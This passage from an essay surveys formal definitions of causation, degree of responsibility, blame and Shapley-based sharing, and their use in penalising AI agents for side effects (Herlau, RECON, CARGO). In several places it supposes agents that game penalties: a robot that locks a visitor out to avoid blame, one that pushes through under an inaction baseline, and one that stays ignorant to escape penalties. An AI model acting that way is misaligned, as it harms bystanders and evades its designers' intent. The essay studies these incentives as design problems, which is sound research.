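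Alechina and colleagues developed their account for teams whose plans fail. Suppose a plan succeeds only if two agents each do a task. If only one agent skips its task, it has degree of responsibility 1 for the failure. If both skip, neither could have saved the plan alone, and each has degree 1/2. When n agents skip their tasks, each has degree 1/n. So an agent that skips its task bears less responsibility when more of its teammates skip theirs, just as the robot did in the crowd of pushers.

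The causal model comes directly from the plan and has variables for whether each agent intends to do its task and whether the task's preconditions hold. This helps to distinguish an agent that didn't intend to do its task from one that couldn't do it. In a road upgrade, for instance, one crew lays cables for the traffic signals and another surfaces the road. If the road is already surfaced, the cable crew can't do its work even if it intends to. Alechina and colleagues suggest using the results to reassign tasks, apply sanctions and decide which agents to trust in future.

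### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know what happened and how the world works. An agent deciding what to do usually knows neither for certain. Chockler and Halpern describe its uncertainty with an epistemic state, which is a set of causal models and contexts that the agent considers possible, each with a probability. The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility the agent should expect its action to have:

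degree of blame = the sum, over all these possibilities, of (probability × degree of responsibility)

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have degree 0. Each marksman thought he had a one-in-ten chance of holding the live bullets, so each has degree of blame 1/10. If the one with the live bullets had been certain that he was firing blanks, his degree of blame would be 0, but his degree of responsibility would still be 1.

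When an agent may be one of several causes, the sum combines both kinds of fraction. Before Suzy throws, suppose she considers four possibilities equally likely:

- **Billy has already shattered the bottle.** Her throw causes nothing, so her degree of responsibility is 0.
- **Billy throws extra hard, and both rocks hit together.** Her degree is 1/2.
- **Billy throws normally, and her rock hits first.** Her degree is 1.
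- **Billy doesn't throw.** Her degree is 1.

Her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8. If we don't consider cases where the perfect thrower misses, her degree of responsibility when her rock hits first is 1/2, and her degree of blame falls to 1/2. The adapted measure also gives 1/2.

### Whose beliefs count?

A doctor gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, not knowing that the drug is dangerous for people with that condition, and the patient dies as a result. The treatment was the only cause of death, so the doctor's degree of responsibility is 1. The doctor's degree of blame depends on which epistemic state we use to calculate it.

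The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if we use what the doctor actually believed, because the doctor didn't consider any model in which the drug kills. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the side effect, since it is well documented in the medical literature, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if we use what the doctor would then have believed. We could also use the doctor's beliefs after the death, when a fatal side effect looks more likely than it did before. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these epistemic states as relevant.

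Their example of a farmer who sprays insecticide shows how much hindsight can change the number. Spraying raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected damage from spraying is 10% of $300, or $30. If the neighbour then catches a cold, the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, because two of every three people who catch a cold after spraying would have caught it anyway. That suggests damages of $100.

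It is safer to judge an AI agent by what it should have believed than by what it actually believed, since a penalty based on its actual beliefs gives it a reason to remain ignorant. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adopt that standard for systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. If the AI confidently makes a mistake that the person would have made too, Qi and colleagues still hold the AI responsible, along with whoever designed the referral mechanism, because they think an AI should always consider that a person might help. This may be a sensible rule for designers, but it holds the AI responsible for not referring a case even when referring it would have made no difference.

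### Alternatives, costs and intentions

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out an agent's intentions and the other actions it could have taken, so they don't offer a full account of moral responsibility. By their definitions, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths from the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. To decide whether he acted wrongly, we would also have to ask what else he could have done and what would have happened as a result.

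Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add both of these elements. To find how blameworthy an action is, they compare it with each alternative and calculate:

δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

Here δ is how much more likely the action made the bad outcome than the alternative would have, or 0 if it didn't make it more likely. The extra cost is how much more costly the alternative is than the action, or 0 if it is no more costly. N must exceed the cost of every available action, and a larger N gives costs less weight. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest result across the alternatives.

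Costs matter because some alternatives are too much to expect of an agent. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost of saving Tom can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to 0. An agent is also blameworthy for a particular outcome only if an alternative would have made that outcome less likely. Suppose an agent leaves a lever alone and six people die. Pulling it would have saved none of the first five but would have cut the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. Ignoring costs, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

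Now suppose the robot pushes the light shelf, believing there is a 60% chance that the visitor will push at the same moment. Its degree of blame, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. To find its blameworthiness, we compare pushing with going round, which would have lowered the chance of a broken vase from 100% to 60%, so δ is 0.4. If the robot loses one more point by going round than by pushing, and N is 10, its blameworthiness is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

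If the robot is certain that the visitor will push, its degree of blame is still 1/2 but its blameworthiness is 0. A penalty proportional to blameworthiness therefore has the same defect as the inaction baseline, and the robot pushes through. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for Jones, who poisons Smith while a third man stands ready to make Jones kill Smith some other way. If that backup plan is certain to work, Jones causes the death and intends it but has blameworthiness 0. They find this reasonable because nobody can be certain of such a plan. But with a 99% reliable backup, Jones's blameworthiness would still be only about 0.01.

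Their account of moral responsibility requires causation and intention as well as blameworthiness. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one doesn't intend the one death, because they would have diverted it even if that person were going to survive. The full definition is more complicated, since a bomber who wants two people dead might plant the bomb even if it made no difference to whether one of them died. Ashton's definition of side effects excludes intended outcomes, so it needs a test of this kind.

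### Dividing blame within a group

When many agents act together, each agent's blameworthiness can be very small. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen at a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, and all 100 do. Each thinks that holding back would have made little difference, so each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, although together they clearly destroyed the stock.

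Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group's blameworthiness. They measure how much less likely the outcome would have been if the group's members had coordinated, then reduce that amount according to how difficult coordination would have been. The fishermen as a group are hardly blameworthy if they share no language, but very blameworthy if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished.

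They then divide the group's blameworthiness with the Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory. Imagine the agents joining a group one at a time in random order. Each agent's share is the average amount by which its arrival increases the group's blameworthiness. This is the only method that satisfies three conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
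- **Symmetry:** renaming the agents makes no difference.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large.

In one worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. One of those five thought each other member had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could raise those chances by applying social pressure at some cost. Given these beliefs, the whole committee has a blameworthiness of about 0.390, and the member's own share is 0.073. If changing their own vote had cost 500 instead of 2,000, their share would be 0.120. A member with the same beliefs and costs who voted yes still has a share of 0.022, because they too could have pressured the others.

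The efficiency condition can be disputed. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no definite share of it belongs to any one ingredient. Qi and colleagues object that both the Shapley value and measures based on actual causation assign more blame to agents that contribute more to a task, which seems unfair to whoever does most of the work.

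To compare shares with degrees of responsibility, suppose that everyone knows all the facts and can coordinate without effort. A group then has blameworthiness 1 if its members could have prevented the outcome by acting differently, and 0 otherwise.

| Case | Degree of responsibility of each | Total | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the winner at 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| Votes for the winner at 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
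| 100 fishermen, all overfishing | 1/91 | 100/91 | 1/100 |
| Two pushes, either of which is enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two pushes, both of which are needed | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

Each fisherman's degree of responsibility is 1/91 because 90 others must hold back before one more holding back can save the fish. The Shapley value also distinguishes between the elections that troubled Chockler and Halpern, giving a share of 1 to the lone voter in the 1–0 election and 1/100 to each member of the majority in the 100–99 election.

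But the Shapley value gives the robot 1/2 whether or not it could have saved the vase by keeping still, so a penalty based on it may not deter the robot. Suppose the shelf is so heavy that it takes six agents to topple it, and the other five are already pushing. The robot's Shapley share is 1/6, so its penalty is about 0.83 and it earns 9.17 points by joining in, compared with 9 for going round. The robot pushes and the vase breaks, although the robot could have prevented this by keeping still. Its degree of responsibility is 1, and a penalty based on that would leave it with 5 points for pushing, so it would go round. If the other five agents received the same penalty, the designer would deduct 30 points in total for a vase worth 5. That would be excessive as compensation, but it gives every agent a reason not to push.

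## How do the definitions apply to agents that act over many steps?

In the examples so far, each agent has usually made a single move, but a working robot makes thousands, and each one can change what the people and machines around it see and do next. Researchers often describe this as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of the world's state, and then chooses an action. The current state and the agents' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state.

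These probabilities aren't enough to identify causes. We can use them to work out how often a vase falls when a robot pushes the shelf, but not whether a particular vase that fell would have stayed up if the robot had kept still. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic therefore rewrite the process as a causal model in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

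### Chance as exogenous noise

The rewriting replaces each chance event with a fixed rule and a noise variable, as if someone had rolled all the dice in advance. At each step, the model has four kinds of equation:

- **State:** depends on the previous state, the previous actions and noise.
- **Observation:** depends on the current state and noise.
- **Information state:** depends on the agent's previous information state, its last action, its new observation and noise. This is everything the agent uses to make its decision.
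- **Action:** depends on the agent's information state and noise. This equation represents the agent's policy.

Only the noise variables are exogenous, so each context produces exactly one history of states and actions. To find out what would have happened if the robot had kept still at step 3, we intervene to set its action at that step to keeping still and leave the noise unchanged. The visitor's policy is still in the model, so the visitor may act differently at step 4.

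The policies stay fixed, although people sometimes change theirs when circumstances change. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds variables for the agents' decision rules, so that an intervention can lead rational agents to choose new strategies. There may then be several Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own), and a causal question may have a different answer in each.

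### Why the data don't settle the counterfactual

To keep the noise fixed, we have to know how it affects the outcome, and we can't learn that from data. In the earlier example, a farmer's spraying raises a neighbour's chance of a cold from 20% to 30%. The spray might give colds to an extra 10% of neighbours and make no difference to the 20% who would have fallen ill anyway. Or it might protect that 20% and give colds to a different 30%. A trial would produce the same figures either way. But in the first case, a third of the people who fell ill would have stayed well without the spraying, and in the second, all of them would have. The farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 only if we assume the first model. Under the second it would be 1, which suggests damages of $300 instead of $100.

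The first model satisfies an assumption called monotonicity, which here means that spraying never prevents a cold. That is enough when there are only two possible outcomes. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the problem also arises with more outcomes, using an example with these probabilities:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
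|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Under the alternative action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

We can model this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. We lay the outcomes end to end along that interval, giving each a width equal to its probability, and the number's position determines which outcome happens. Suppose outcome 2 happened. If the outcomes are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the alternative action the same number would have produced outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have produced outcome 4. Both models give every outcome the right probability under each action, so no experiment could tell them apart.

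The first answer is strange, because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out that answer with a condition they call counterfactual stability, which allows the outcome to change only to one that has become more likely relative to the outcome that happened.

Their Gumbel-max model satisfies the condition. It gives each outcome a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score happens. To compute the counterfactual, we change the probabilities but keep the noise consistent with what happened. In the example, this gives a 77% chance that outcome 2 would still have happened and a 23% chance of outcome 4.

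Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test such assumptions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead calculates the range of answers across all compatible models. That range is often 0 to 1, which is useless, so the method narrows it by assuming counterfactual stability and a form of monotonicity.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also allow for errors in probabilities estimated from limited data. They look for the fewest changes to an agent's actions that would have led to a better outcome under every model they consider. For example, changing one dose might have saved a patient with sepsis under the best estimate of the probabilities, but not under other estimates that fit the data. But if an impact penalty applied only when all the models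 agreed, an agent would escape it more often when there was less data.

### Two poisonings

Even when we know the whole causal model, the definitions can give odd results for agents that react to what has already happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with two poisonings.

In the first example, an assassin can reach the victim's table twice before dinner and poisons the water on each visit unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it on the first visit and leaves it alone on the second, and the victim dies. Preventing the first poisoning wouldn't save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the water on the second visit. If but-for causes can contain several actions, the cause is poisoning the water on the first visit together with *not* poisoning it on the second. It seems wrong to count the assassin's restraint as part of the cause. The 2015 Halpern–Pearl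 version avoids this by holding the second action fixed, which makes the first poisoning a cause by itself.

In the second example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under the 2015 version, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if we hold fixed that the wine was poisoned. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the victim would have died either way. The bodyguard's choice is also a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions.

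A normality condition doesn't fix this. Given the assassin's intentions, a world in which the poison and antidote end up in the same drink is less normal than the actual one. Every way of showing that someone caused the death requires considering such a world, so under this condition neither the assassin nor the bodyguard counts as a cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore require a definition to have two properties:

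- **Counterfactual eligibility:** an action can be part of a cause only if its agent would have had the same information state in the imagined world used to show this. The assassin's restraint fails, because in that world the assassin would have found clean water on the second visit.
- **Actual cause-witness minimality:** no smaller part of the cause and its contingency can also supply a cause with its contingency. The bodyguard's choice fails, because the contingency is that the assassin poisoned the wine, and that action is already a cause by itself.

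Their replacement definition starts with a set of actions that we could change to prevent the outcome, where changing only some of them would not be enough. All other actions continue to follow the agents' policies. Within this set, the actions whose agents would still have had the same information state form the cause, and the others form the contingency.

One could defend the 2015 version by pointing out that the assassin really did poison the wine, so we may hold that fact fixed. Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that the assassin did so only because the antidote was in the water. I find this convincing for the bodyguard, but their definition doesn't solve all the problems in the storeroom:

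| Is this a cause? | But-for, allowing sets | 2015 | 2022 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first poisoning of the water | Part | Yes | Yes |
| The assassin's restraint on the second visit | Part | No | No |
| The bodyguard's choice of the water | No | Yes | No |
| The robot's passing, when it provokes the visitor to shove the shelf | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The push of a robot that copies the visitor | No | No | No |
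| The visitor's push, when it comes just too late | Part | No | Part |

The replacement still attributes the visitor's provoked shove to the robot and still clears a robot that copies the visitor. The last row assumes that the visitor pushed without seeing what the robot had done. The replacement gives a worse answer there than the 2015 version because it allows only actions as contingencies, so we can't hold fixed the fact that the visitor's push didn't topple the vase.

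### The Goofspiel experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a team version of the card game Goofspiel to find out how often the older definitions violate the two properties. Two teams of two players play with cards numbered 1 to N. In each round, the players see a prize card and each play a card from their hand. The team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize's value. The team with more points after N rounds wins the game.

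The two agents followed fixed rules, while their opponents chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents failed to win and searched for combinations of up to four actions that would have changed the result.

The outcome of even a short game can have many causes. In one five-round game, every player matched the prize in every round, producing a 0–0 draw. Under the replacement definition, the draw has 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative and a contingency. For instance, one agent could have won the game for its team by opening with a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5, which would have lost the first prize but saved a high card for later.

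When N was 6, the two agents took 12 actions in each game. In most of these games, the 2015 version counted two or more actions as parts of causes that the eligibility property rules out, and the but-for test did this for three or more. In most games, the 2015 version also found at least four causes that violated minimality, out of 13 or more in total.

The researchers then corrected these violations and recalculated the agents' degrees of responsibility using the Chockler–Halpern measure and four new measures. The new measures average over many causes and prevent an agent from lowering its own degree by planning further mistakes. The largest total change in the two agents' degrees ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

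These figures come from the games with the largest changes, so they don't show what is typical. Correcting the minimality violations changed the Chockler–Halpern degrees in only one of the 250 games. The researchers also used their own properties as the standard, without checking whether people would find the corrected verdicts fairer. They assumed full knowledge of the noise and every agent's policy, which a designer would rarely have outside a simulation.

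### Responsibility for a strategy

We can avoid some of these counterfactual problems by judging an agent's strategy instead of what happened on one occasion. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) measures how much each agent's strategy raises the probability of a bad outcome. It uses the Shapley value to divide the increase among the agents, assuming that any agents outside the group being considered do their best to prevent the outcome.

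In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction. The chance of a crash is 12% if both brake, 20% if only the first brakes, 60% if only the second brakes, and 100% if neither brakes.

Suppose neither car brakes. The first car's failure to brake adds 48 percentage points to the risk if the second car brakes and 80 if it doesn't. The average is 64, so the first car's degree of responsibility is 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The first car has the higher degree because it is better able to stop on snow. The two degrees add up to 0.88, which leaves out the 12% risk that the cars could not have avoided.

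Mu and Najib prove that the degrees add up to the avoidable part of the risk. Agents that contribute equally have equal degrees, and an agent that contributes nothing has degree 0. The calculation uses only the probabilities of what follows from each choice, so it needs no Gumbel-max assumption. But the degrees don't measure actual causation, because they are the same whether or not the cars crash.

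Mu and Najib also subtract λ times an agent's degree from its reward, much as an impact penalty would. With λ at 10, they report an equilibrium in which the first car brakes with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.625. But their formulas for this give both cars a degree of 0 when neither brakes, which contradicts the earlier values of 0.64 and 0.24.

If we apply their definition to the payoffs they state, the first car always brakes and the second never does. The second car loses 2 points by braking and lowers the risk of a crash only from 20% to 12%, so braking is not worthwhile until λ exceeds 24. They also assume that an agent's strategy depends only on the current state, so their method can't represent an agent that remembers an earlier warning.

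### Gaps and diffusion

A stricter approach is to hold an agent responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the outcome wouldn't happen. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, apply this standard to agents that each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what earlier agents did. An agent is responsible if, on its turn, it could have taken an action that would prevent the outcome whatever later agents did.

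This can leave nobody responsible, which is called a responsibility gap. Suppose a prisoner will be executed unless both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. The board refuses, and the prisoner is executed. The board isn't responsible, because the governor could have refused even if the board had agreed. The governor isn't responsible either, because the board's refusal had already made the execution certain.

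The opposite problem is diffusion, in which more than one agent is responsible. For example, if fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, and each can blame the other.

Having agents choose in sequence can close a responsibility gap. Suppose at least one woman and one man among Ann, Bob and Charles must wear matching costumes, but all three choose different colours. If they choose simultaneously, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so no one is responsible and there is a gap. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so both are responsible, which is diffusion. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible. But no order closes the gap in the clemency case, and putting simultaneous choices in order never removes existing diffusion.

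In the storeroom example, this standard leads to the other half of Turner's dilemma. A robot that provokes the visitor into shoving the shelf isn't responsible, because the visitor might have shoved it anyway, and by the same reasoning neither is a robot that threatens the visitor.

Jiang and Naumov also study how hard it is to check a decision procedure, described by a logical formula, for these problems. They prove that checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that…". Checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, which adds another "for every" and is probably harder. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither problem is only Π₂-complete. Their model doesn't include chance, hidden information or agents that act more than once.

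### When change is continuous

All these models move in discrete steps, but some harms build up gradually after an action. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) consider a nuclear plant whose core starts at −50 degrees in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*. A pipe ruptures at 5 seconds, and the core begins to warm by 35 degrees per second. The cooling system fails at 15 seconds, which raises the warming rate to 100 degrees per second. Someone measures the radiation at 20 seconds, the core passes 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds, and someone repairs the pipe at 26 seconds.

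Khan and colleagues define the primary cause as the action that brought about the conditions under which the core crossed the threshold. Here it is the cooling failure. The later radiation measurement had no effect on the temperature. They prove that an effect has at most one primary cause, and that this cause stays the same for as long as the effect lasts. They also give a second definition, based on which actions contributed to the effect, and prove it equivalent to the first.

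The way to test the result is to remove the primary cause and see whether another action takes its place. If so, that action is removed too, and the process repeats until no primary cause remains. The effect should then disappear, unless the conditions that produced it were present from the start. In one example, the core would have reached only 685 degrees by 26 seconds without the cooling failure.

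Without the pipe rupture, the core would have been at 555 degrees at that point, so the rupture also made a difference, but the definition identifies only the cooling failure. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't prove the definition correct, because a rule that always called the last action the cause would also pass. They leave indirect causes and combined effects for future work. Their model also puts actions in a single sequence, even when two happen at the same time, and allows only one primary cause. If a robot and a visitor push a shelf at the same moment, at most one of the pushes can be the primary cause of its fall.

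## Can an agent be trained to avoid being the cause of harm?

Once a designer can grade how far an agent caused a change, the grade can go into the impact penalty. The agent then receives:

task reward − β × the sum, over all changes, of (harm × degree)

Here harm is a number for how bad the change is, degree is the agent's degree of responsibility or blame for it, and β sets the penalty's weight. We can call this an attributed penalty. Mu and Najib's λ penalty is a special case with a single bad outcome.

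*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two accounts of harm. On the causal account, a decision harms a person if it causes the harm. On the counterfactual account, it harms her if she would have been better off without it. Using the counterfactual account for the harm term would undo the benefit of attribution. When the robot and the visitor push the shelf together, the vase's owner would have been no better off without the robot's push, so the harm and the penalty would both be 0, whatever the robot's degree of responsibility. It is better to have the harm term measure only the damage and let the degree of responsibility account for causation.

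Counterfactual harm is also hard to measure. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a person as harmed when an action that is better on average turns out worse for that person. In the farmer example, not spraying is better on average. It harms nobody under one model of the spray and 20% of the neighbours under the other, and a trial can't show which model is true.

### Three penalties on the shelf

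Suppose the visitor is about to push the shelf whatever the robot does. The robot can push at the same moment, go round, or spend 2 points locking the visitor out before going round. With a 5-point penalty for a broken vase, it earns:

| Robot's choice | Penalty on all changes | Penalty with an inaction baseline | Attributed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5 | **10** | 7.5 |
| Go round | 4 | 9 | **9** |
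| Lock the visitor out, then go round | **7** | 7 | 7 |

As before, the penalty on all changes makes the robot clingy, and the inaction baseline lets it push through. The robot leaves both the vase and the visitor alone only with the attributed penalty.

This result assumes that the robot's failure to stop the visitor doesn't count as a cause. If it does, going round earns only 4 points and the robot locks the door again. The attributed penalty also makes no difference when the visitor shoves the shelf because the robot passed. The robot's passing is a but-for cause of the fall here, so going round earns 4 points under all three penalties and locking the door earns 7.

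Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give a graphical test for this kind of behaviour. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it can gain by using its decision to influence that variable. They prove that, for a single decision, such an incentive is possible only if a causal path runs from the decision through the variable to the agent's reward. With a penalty on all changes, such a path runs from the lock through the visitor's push and the vase to the reward.

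An attributed penalty doesn't remove this path completely. The robot's penalty is 5 if it pushes alone and 2.5 if the visitor pushes too. The visitor's behaviour therefore still affects the robot's reward, but now the robot may gain from the visitor joining in.

### The camper and the pyromaniac

Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, trained an agent with a penalty of this kind. In the experiment's scenario, Albert is camping in a dry forest and wants to light a fire. He can camp at a safe spot or at an unsafe one, which is easier to reach but where his fire will burn down the forest. A pyromaniac will burn down the forest whatever Albert does.

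The agent plays Albert. It earns 10 points for camping safely and 20 for camping unsafely, and loses 100 if the forest burns. Since the forest always burns eventually, the agent's total is −90 for camping safely, −80 for camping unsafely and −100 for not camping. An agent that maximises this reward therefore camps unsafely. An inaction baseline would not change this choice, because the forest burns even if the agent does nothing.

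Herlau's method changes the reward as follows:

1. The designer supplies a causal model with variables for the agent's choice, the campfire, the pyromaniac's action and the forest fire. The designer also specifies how events in the simulation set the model's exogenous variables.
2. When the forest burns, the program uses the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition to find every actual cause. If the agent camped unsafely and the pyromaniac also lit a fire, both are causes.
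3. The program estimates how much blame the agent deserves for each cause.
4. It multiplies the 100-point loss by the highest of these blame values and trains the agent on the result.

The training uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The agent has to learn which of the model's variables it can influence.

Herlau measures blame by how much an action hastens an event:

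blame = 1 − (expected steps until the event after this action) / (expected steps if the agent delayed it as long as possible)

If the forest would last another 10 steps at best and an unsafe campfire cuts this to 1, the agent's blame is 0.9. Measuring blame by changes in probability would be misleading here, because an episode ends when the forest burns. If the agent burns it down first, the pyromaniac never acts, so the pyromaniac's behaviour appears to be under the agent's control.

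The program also stores the longest delay that was available earlier, minus the steps that have passed since, so an agent that does something catastrophic can't escape blame by behaving perfectly afterwards. But if it gets back to a safe state, its blame disappears. Herlau compares this to a habitually reckless driver who has an accident on a day of careful driving and shouldn't be blamed for it.

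In the experiment, the pyromaniac had a 10% chance of lighting a fire at each step. Herlau trained 50 agents of each kind and tested each one on 100 episodes, scoring them with the original rewards:

| Setting | Return with the causal penalty | Return with ordinary Q-learning | Blame for the unsafe campfire | Blame for the pyromaniac's fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | −90.008 | −80.000 | 0.989 | 0.002 |
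| p = 0.7 | −90.640 | −82.286 | 0.741 | 0.016 |

The agents with the causal penalty learned to camp safely, while the ordinary agents learned to burn down the forest. The blame values show that this happened for the intended reason, since the agents were assigned almost no blame for the pyromaniac's fire.

Herlau defines p as the chance that an action has no effect, which seems to be a mistake. Under that definition, if p were 1, no agent could camp and every return would be −100. The results make sense if p is the chance that the action works.

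In this simulation, the agent gives up 10 points for nothing, since the forest burns either way. A real agent could rarely be so sure that a pyromaniac would start the fire. A more serious limitation is that Herlau's agent had no way of stopping the pyromaniac, so the experiment doesn't test for clinginess.

The blame formula suggests that the agent would be clingy. Suppose the agent could lock up the pyromaniac, raising the expected time until the pyromaniac's fire from 10 steps to 100. Its blame for leaving the pyromaniac free would then be 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. Locking up a pyromaniac may be reasonable, but the formula would also assign the agent blame for leaving a clumsy visitor free.

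### Splitting a penalty among robots

Herlau's agent was the only learner in its forest. Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider teams of robots that do little or no damage individually but can do damage together, for example by blocking a narrow corridor with several large shelves. In their method, RECON, each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty for the side effects of all the plans and divides it among the robots. Finally, the robots plan again, using their shares of the penalty only to choose among plans that do their tasks equally well.

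To find a robot's share, RECON asks how low the joint penalty could have been if that robot had done something different. It changes only features that matter to the side effect and that the robot controls, such as the size of the shelf it is carrying. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the calculation is:

b = ½ × (M + R − L)

share = R × b / (the sum of b over all the robots)

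R is the actual joint penalty, L is the lowest penalty the robot could have achieved by changing its own features, and M is the highest possible joint penalty. Adding M keeps the shares from becoming negative.

It also means a robot that couldn't have helped still gets some of the blame. Suppose there are two robots, M is 10 and R is 6. One robot could have reduced the penalty to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, so its b is ½ × (10 + 6 − 2) = 7. The other couldn't have reduced the penalty, so its b is ½ × (10 + 6 − 6) = 5. The first robot's share is 6 × 7/12 = 3.5 and the second's is 2.5.

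b always lies between M/2 and M, so the most responsible robot never receives more than twice the penalty of one that could have prevented nothing. Suppose R and M are both 10 in a team of 25, and one robot could have prevented all the damage while the others could have prevented none. The other 24 robots would together receive 92% of the penalty. Mu and Najib's Shapley method, by contrast, assigns zero responsibility to an agent that makes no difference.

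Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings:

- **Seabed:** robots collect chemical samples and can damage coral if several of them carry samples near it.
- **Kitchen:** robots cook soup and should keep the food away from garbage bins.
- **Warehouse:** robots carry shelves through narrow corridors that people also use.

The experiments compared RECON with robots that ignored side effects and with two existing ways of taking other agents into account. The difference reward compares the joint penalty with what it would have been had one robot acted differently, and the "considerate" reward combines a robot's own reward with the effects on others. When half of the robots revised their plans, RECON consistently produced lower penalties than these methods in all three settings. With 100 robots, the basic version of RECON took about 4 minutes on the seabed, 12 in the warehouse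 and 205 in the kitchen.

They also tested RECON on two real wheeled robots, using a version that had learned to predict penalties in new situations. The robots encountered damaging states 10.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% when they ignored side effects, 38.9% with the difference reward, and 46.8% with the considerate reward.

RECON probably works despite its flattened shares because it still ranks the robots correctly, and that ranking determined which ones revised their plans. But the comparison with the difference reward may be unfair. The paper's formula for the difference reward compares the actual penalty with the highest one the robot could have caused, not the lowest. If the experiments used that formula, the difference reward was a weak competitor. RECON also needs a monitor that can already identify harmful side effects, so it can't deal with changes that nobody anticipated.

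### Does attribution help?

A newer system, *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026), tests more directly whether it matters who gets the blame. It trains simulated self-driving cars to merge onto a main road alongside simulated human drivers. A car's responsibility is defined as the extra risk its action creates compared with a safer version of its current policy. If every available action is equally risky, the car has no responsibility, so this measure avoids RECON's problem with innocent robots.

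To estimate the risk of an action, the system generates eight possible futures for each affected car, each five steps long, and averages the two worst. It adds up the extra risk to each car separately, so that making one car safer doesn't cancel out a danger to another. Teng and colleagues require cars with more responsibility to reduce their risk by more when the system updates their policies, rather than subtracting responsibility from the reward.

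In dense traffic, the cars merged successfully in 31.0% of episodes and crashed in 4.7%. The best rival methods achieved 18.7% and 10.7% respectively. To isolate the effect of attribution, Teng and colleagues also trained a version that divided responsibility equally, and another with neither responsibility nor the safety step that uses it. In light traffic, the results were:

| Version | Success | Crashes | Average speed (m/s) |
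|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility by avoidable risk | 88.0% | 2.0% | 24.9 |
| Equal responsibility | 59.3% | 7.0% | 16.2 |
| No responsibility or safety step | 86.0% | 7.7% | 23.0 |

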